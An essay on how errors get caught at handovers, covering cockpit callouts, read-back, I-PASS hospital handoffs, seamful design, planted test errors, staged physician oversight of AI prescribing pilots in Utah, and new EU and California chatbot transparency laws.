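Many airlines require pilots to announce mode changes to each other. The callout turns a few letters on a display into something the other pilot can hear and question, so it mainly helps pilots speak up about what they notice. A junior pilot who has to say every mode aloud does not need to decide whether a particular change is worth mentioning.

A pilot can announce only the mode changes he notices. In Björklund's simulated flights, the pilot flying looked at 56% of them, so a callout rule would have covered little more than half unless it also made him look more. A synthetic voice could announce every change, but there were dozens an hour, and crews might soon treat the voice the way the Riyadh doctors treated duplicate-drug alerts. On the Asiana flight, hearing "hold" would have helped only a pilot who remembered what that mode did to the engines.

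Read-back can catch mistakes that the listener has not noticed. In *Improving Patient Safety by Repeating (Read-Back) Telephone Reports of Critical Information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004), laboratory staff asked for a read-back when they phoned in urgent results. In 822 calls they found 29 errors, about one for every 28 calls, and could correct them immediately. That makes read-back worth the few seconds it adds to each call.

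With read-back, the speaker still has to listen to the reply, and air traffic controllers did this much less reliably for taxiing aircraft than for aircraft in cruise. Read-back also catches only errors in transmission. A perfect read-back by the Southwest crew at Austin would not have made their take-off clearance any less dangerous. Read-back is more useful against a wrong instruction when a third party hears it, as the FedEx crew did, or when the listener has to restate the message in her own words.

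I-PASS, a method for handing over hospital patients, includes this. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (with plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor sums up what she has heard and asks questions. This might well have saved the patient with the spinal drain, because the night anaesthetist would have had to say how she meant to remove the drain, and the head anaesthetist knew that the plan was to use general anaesthesia.

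Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested I-PASS with junior doctors at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada. Over 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. The spoken handover took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after I-PASS was introduced.

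The study compared two periods, so other improvements could have contributed to the result. But unpreventable injuries hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients were not simply healthier. The hospitals introduced the spoken method along with training, observation by senior doctors and a new written form, and the totals don't show which of these had an effect. The totals also don't separate errors that the newcomer found from errors that a better briefing prevented. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here for any remedy, and the remedy made handovers more conspicuous without making them longer.

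AI agents could borrow the last step. A receiving agent could start by stating what the customer wants and which claims nobody has yet checked against a record. It is unclear whether a language model would find another model's mistakes this way or just paraphrase them.

### Showing the joins

Seamful design, a school that grew out of Weiser's idea of "beautiful seams", deliberately shows people some of the places where one system meets another or where a system reaches the limits of its information. Phone maps, for example, draw a circle around the user's position and widen it as the signal gets worse.

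The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows how such a circle could help. The ship's receiver replaced satellite positions with estimates but still displayed them as exact points. If it had drawn a circle around each estimate and widened it by half a mile every hour, roughly the rate at which the ship drifted, the circle would have reached the shoal by the time of the grounding. Its radius would have been about 17 miles. The lookout's report of blue and white water would then have fitted what the officer saw on his screen.

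A good seam leaves a trace of the handover and shows people what kind of error to expect. This helps them recognize errors, which an alarm or a bare label does not. A customer learns less from "This answer comes from an AI" than from "no published policy supports this answer". But the designer has to know where the weak point is, and in the ship's case would have had to guess a plausible rate of drift.

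There is little evidence that seams help people catch errors. Much of the early work consisted of demonstrations. In the mobile game *Treasure*, for example, players picked up virtual coins where wireless coverage was poor and had to find good coverage to bank them, so they learned where the network was weak. This shows that people can understand and use a seam when they have a reason to care, but it doesn't show that a busy nurse would do the same.

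### Planting errors and collecting reports

People look less carefully for things they rarely find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

Airport security services deal with this problem by planting errors. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage, then tells screeners whether they caught them. A hospital or support desk could do the same with faulty AI outputs, as long as it withdrew each one before it caused harm. Planted errors keep reviewers attentive and also measure how well they catch errors, which almost nothing else does. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors probably catches about 80% of real errors of the same kind. If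 the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones, this estimate will be too high.

The method suits people whose job is to check. A company can hardly test its customers by sending them false answers, so bystanders instead need an easy way to report what they happen to notice. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, the source of Norman's fuel-leak story, sends reports from people throughout aviation to someone who will read them. It makes speaking up safer by keeping reports confidential and giving pilots who use it some protection from penalties.

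A comment box is not enough for reporting faults. Comments that doctors typed while overriding alerts exposed several software faults in American hospitals. But in Riyadh, doctors commented on only about one override in 300, and 68% of those comments were gibberish such as "Gjgfh", typed to get past a nuisance. People who want to report a fault need a separate button and an occasional reply, or they will conclude that nobody reads the reports.

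### Utah withdraws its physicians in stages

Another approach is to keep a full human check at first and remove it gradually as evidence builds up. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's plan:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
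| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Three | All later patients | A physician checks 10% of each month's prescriptions, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

In the pilot described in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, adult patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The AI handles only treatments that go on the skin. Patients can message a physician at any time and have weekly check-ins. The company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. To move on, it needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

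Patients give informed consent, so they can see the handover from doctor to AI, but they may not see the later handovers from one level of review to the next. The app could look much the same to patient 99, whose prescription two physicians have approved, and to patient 900, whose prescription probably nobody has read.

The tests for moving on are reasonable but weak, because the samples are small. If the AI's true rate of agreement with physicians were 93%, it would have about a 29% chance of agreeing with them on at least 95 of 100 patients. A serious harm that affected one patient in 1,000 would have a 55% chance of not appearing among the first 600. Agreement may also be inflated, since physicians who see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion tend to lean towards it, as the radiologists did with their suggested ratings. Nolla could reduce this by having the physicians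 write their own prescription first.

In an earlier pilot in Utah, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions. According to Healthesystems, the pilot has three stages: 250 patients are reviewed before renewal, then 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and then 5–10% are sampled each month. After five months the pilot was still in its first stage. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the state in April to suspend the pilot. Results published in May suggested that the AI had generally agreed with physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians had supplied the data. The state has begun an independent review.

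### What a 10% sample can catch

How much protection remains in stage three depends on how common the errors are. Suppose Nolla's AI issues *N* prescriptions in some period, a share *e* of them are faulty, a physician samples a share *s* at random, and she recognises a faulty one with probability *r*. The chance that she catches at least one is

1 − (1 − *s* × *r* × *e*)ᴺ.

With 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample and a physician who recognises 80% of faulty prescriptions, this gives:

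| Faulty prescriptions | Number issued per month | Chance of catching one in a month | Chance in nine months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in 100 | 10 | 55% | Over 99% |
| One in 1,000 | 1 | 8% | 51% |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 7% |

Stage three could last at most about nine months in a one-year pilot. Sampling weekly instead of monthly would not change these totals if the share stayed at 10%. The chance of catching a one-in-1,000 error in any single week would be about 2%, but the physician would catch the errors she did find sooner.

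Each faulty prescription has an 8% chance of discovery, so on average between 12 and 13 patients will have received one by the time the physician finds the first. If the error is rarer, discovery takes longer, but the average number of patients stays the same. If she reviewed every case, as in stage two, the average would be 1.25.

If one in five patients who received a faulty prescription noticed and complained, the chance of discovery would rise from 8% to about 26%, and the average number of patients affected would fall to about four. Complaints would then reveal more errors than the sample. They would help most with errors that people can feel or see, such as a cream that burns. KSL quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying that patients who do not get the results they want go to a clinician, so a treatment that fails visibly should also come to light. Complaints would not help if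 a patient's skin improved while the AI missed something more serious, because the patient would have no reason to complain.

Errors are rare for the physician too. If she checks 100 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is faulty, she will see a real error about once every ten months, and by then may well have stopped expecting one. Planted errors would help, and would replace the guess of 80% with a measurement.

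Utah receives monthly reports from Nolla. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) also gives the company a financial reason to look for errors, because it bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. For the Doctronic pilot, the office also invites comments from the public. After about three months, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the office's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still authorising every request at that point, so this is little evidence of what the public would notice once that authorisation ended.

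### What the law requires

Some marks are now compulsory. The European Union has enforced the transparency rules of its AI Act since 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). Article 50 of the Act requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Companies that do not comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover (Chen, *AI Regulation Brings €15M Fines for Opaque Chatbots*, 2026). The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July (John, *AI, deepfakes and chatbots, transparency obligations will change from 2 August*, 2026).

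The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are on hold (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). These rules bear more directly on error-catching because they call for human oversight and name automation bias as something overseers should be aware of.

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) takes effect on 1 January 2027. *California Gives Customers the Right to a Human Agent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that offer Californians a customer service chatbot. These companies may not pass the chatbot off as a person. A customer who asks for a human must get one within 15 minutes, or a callback within one business day. An April draft required only a "good faith effort" to meet the 15-minute limit, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). Faisal describes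 the final law as guaranteeing at least a genuine attempt, which suggests that some of this flexibility survived.

Public prosecutors enforce the law. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) lists the maximum penalty as $10,000, while PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) lists it as $5,000 per violation.

A coalition letter from CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the bill could raise costs, put stress on employees and make service worse. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) criticised an earlier draft, which set a five-minute limit, as too rigid. These objections have some force. Ten workers who each need six minutes per customer can help 100 customers an hour. If an outage makes 300 people ask for a human in one hour, 200 will still be waiting when it ends,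 and the last will wait another two hours. The callback option in the final law eases this problem, but customers will still have to wait for help when a fault has affected many people at once.

### Would either law help anyone notice an error?

The European rule would probably have required Cursor to label its chatbot, Sam, as AI, at least for European customers. The label gives people a reason to check its answers, but it doesn't change the other links in the chain. People who see the same label on every chat window may also stop noticing it, much as doctors stop noticing alerts.

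The duty covers only handovers from people to AI. A company meets it by telling users they are talking to an AI, and can then replace the model without notifying them. The duty also doesn't cover people working unseen behind an apparently automatic system, as they did at Presto's drive-throughs.

California's law helps at the customer's end, where someone who has noticed an error can reach a person who may be able to correct it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) describes the problem the law was meant to address as "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies. The law does much less for a customer who hasn't noticed an error. Jake Moffatt believed what Air Canada's chatbot told him about bereavement fares, so he would have had no reason to ask for a human until the airline refused his refund.

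The bill could have a useful side effect, because it keeps some support workers who might otherwise have lost their jobs, and they will hear about the problems the chatbot could not solve. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the union that sponsored the bill, the Communications Workers of America, wanted to protect jobs. Whether those workers catch more errors will depend partly on whether they see the whole chat or only the chatbot's summary.

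PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building the transfer from chatbot to human into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This pricing makes escalation cheaper for the company running the chatbot, but it also gives Zendesk a reason to have its AI finish as many conversations as possible.

The same products could count requests for a human by subject, much as some hospitals count how often each alert appears. If requests about refunds tripled in a day, someone could look for a faulty answer before most of the customers who had believed it discovered it was wrong.
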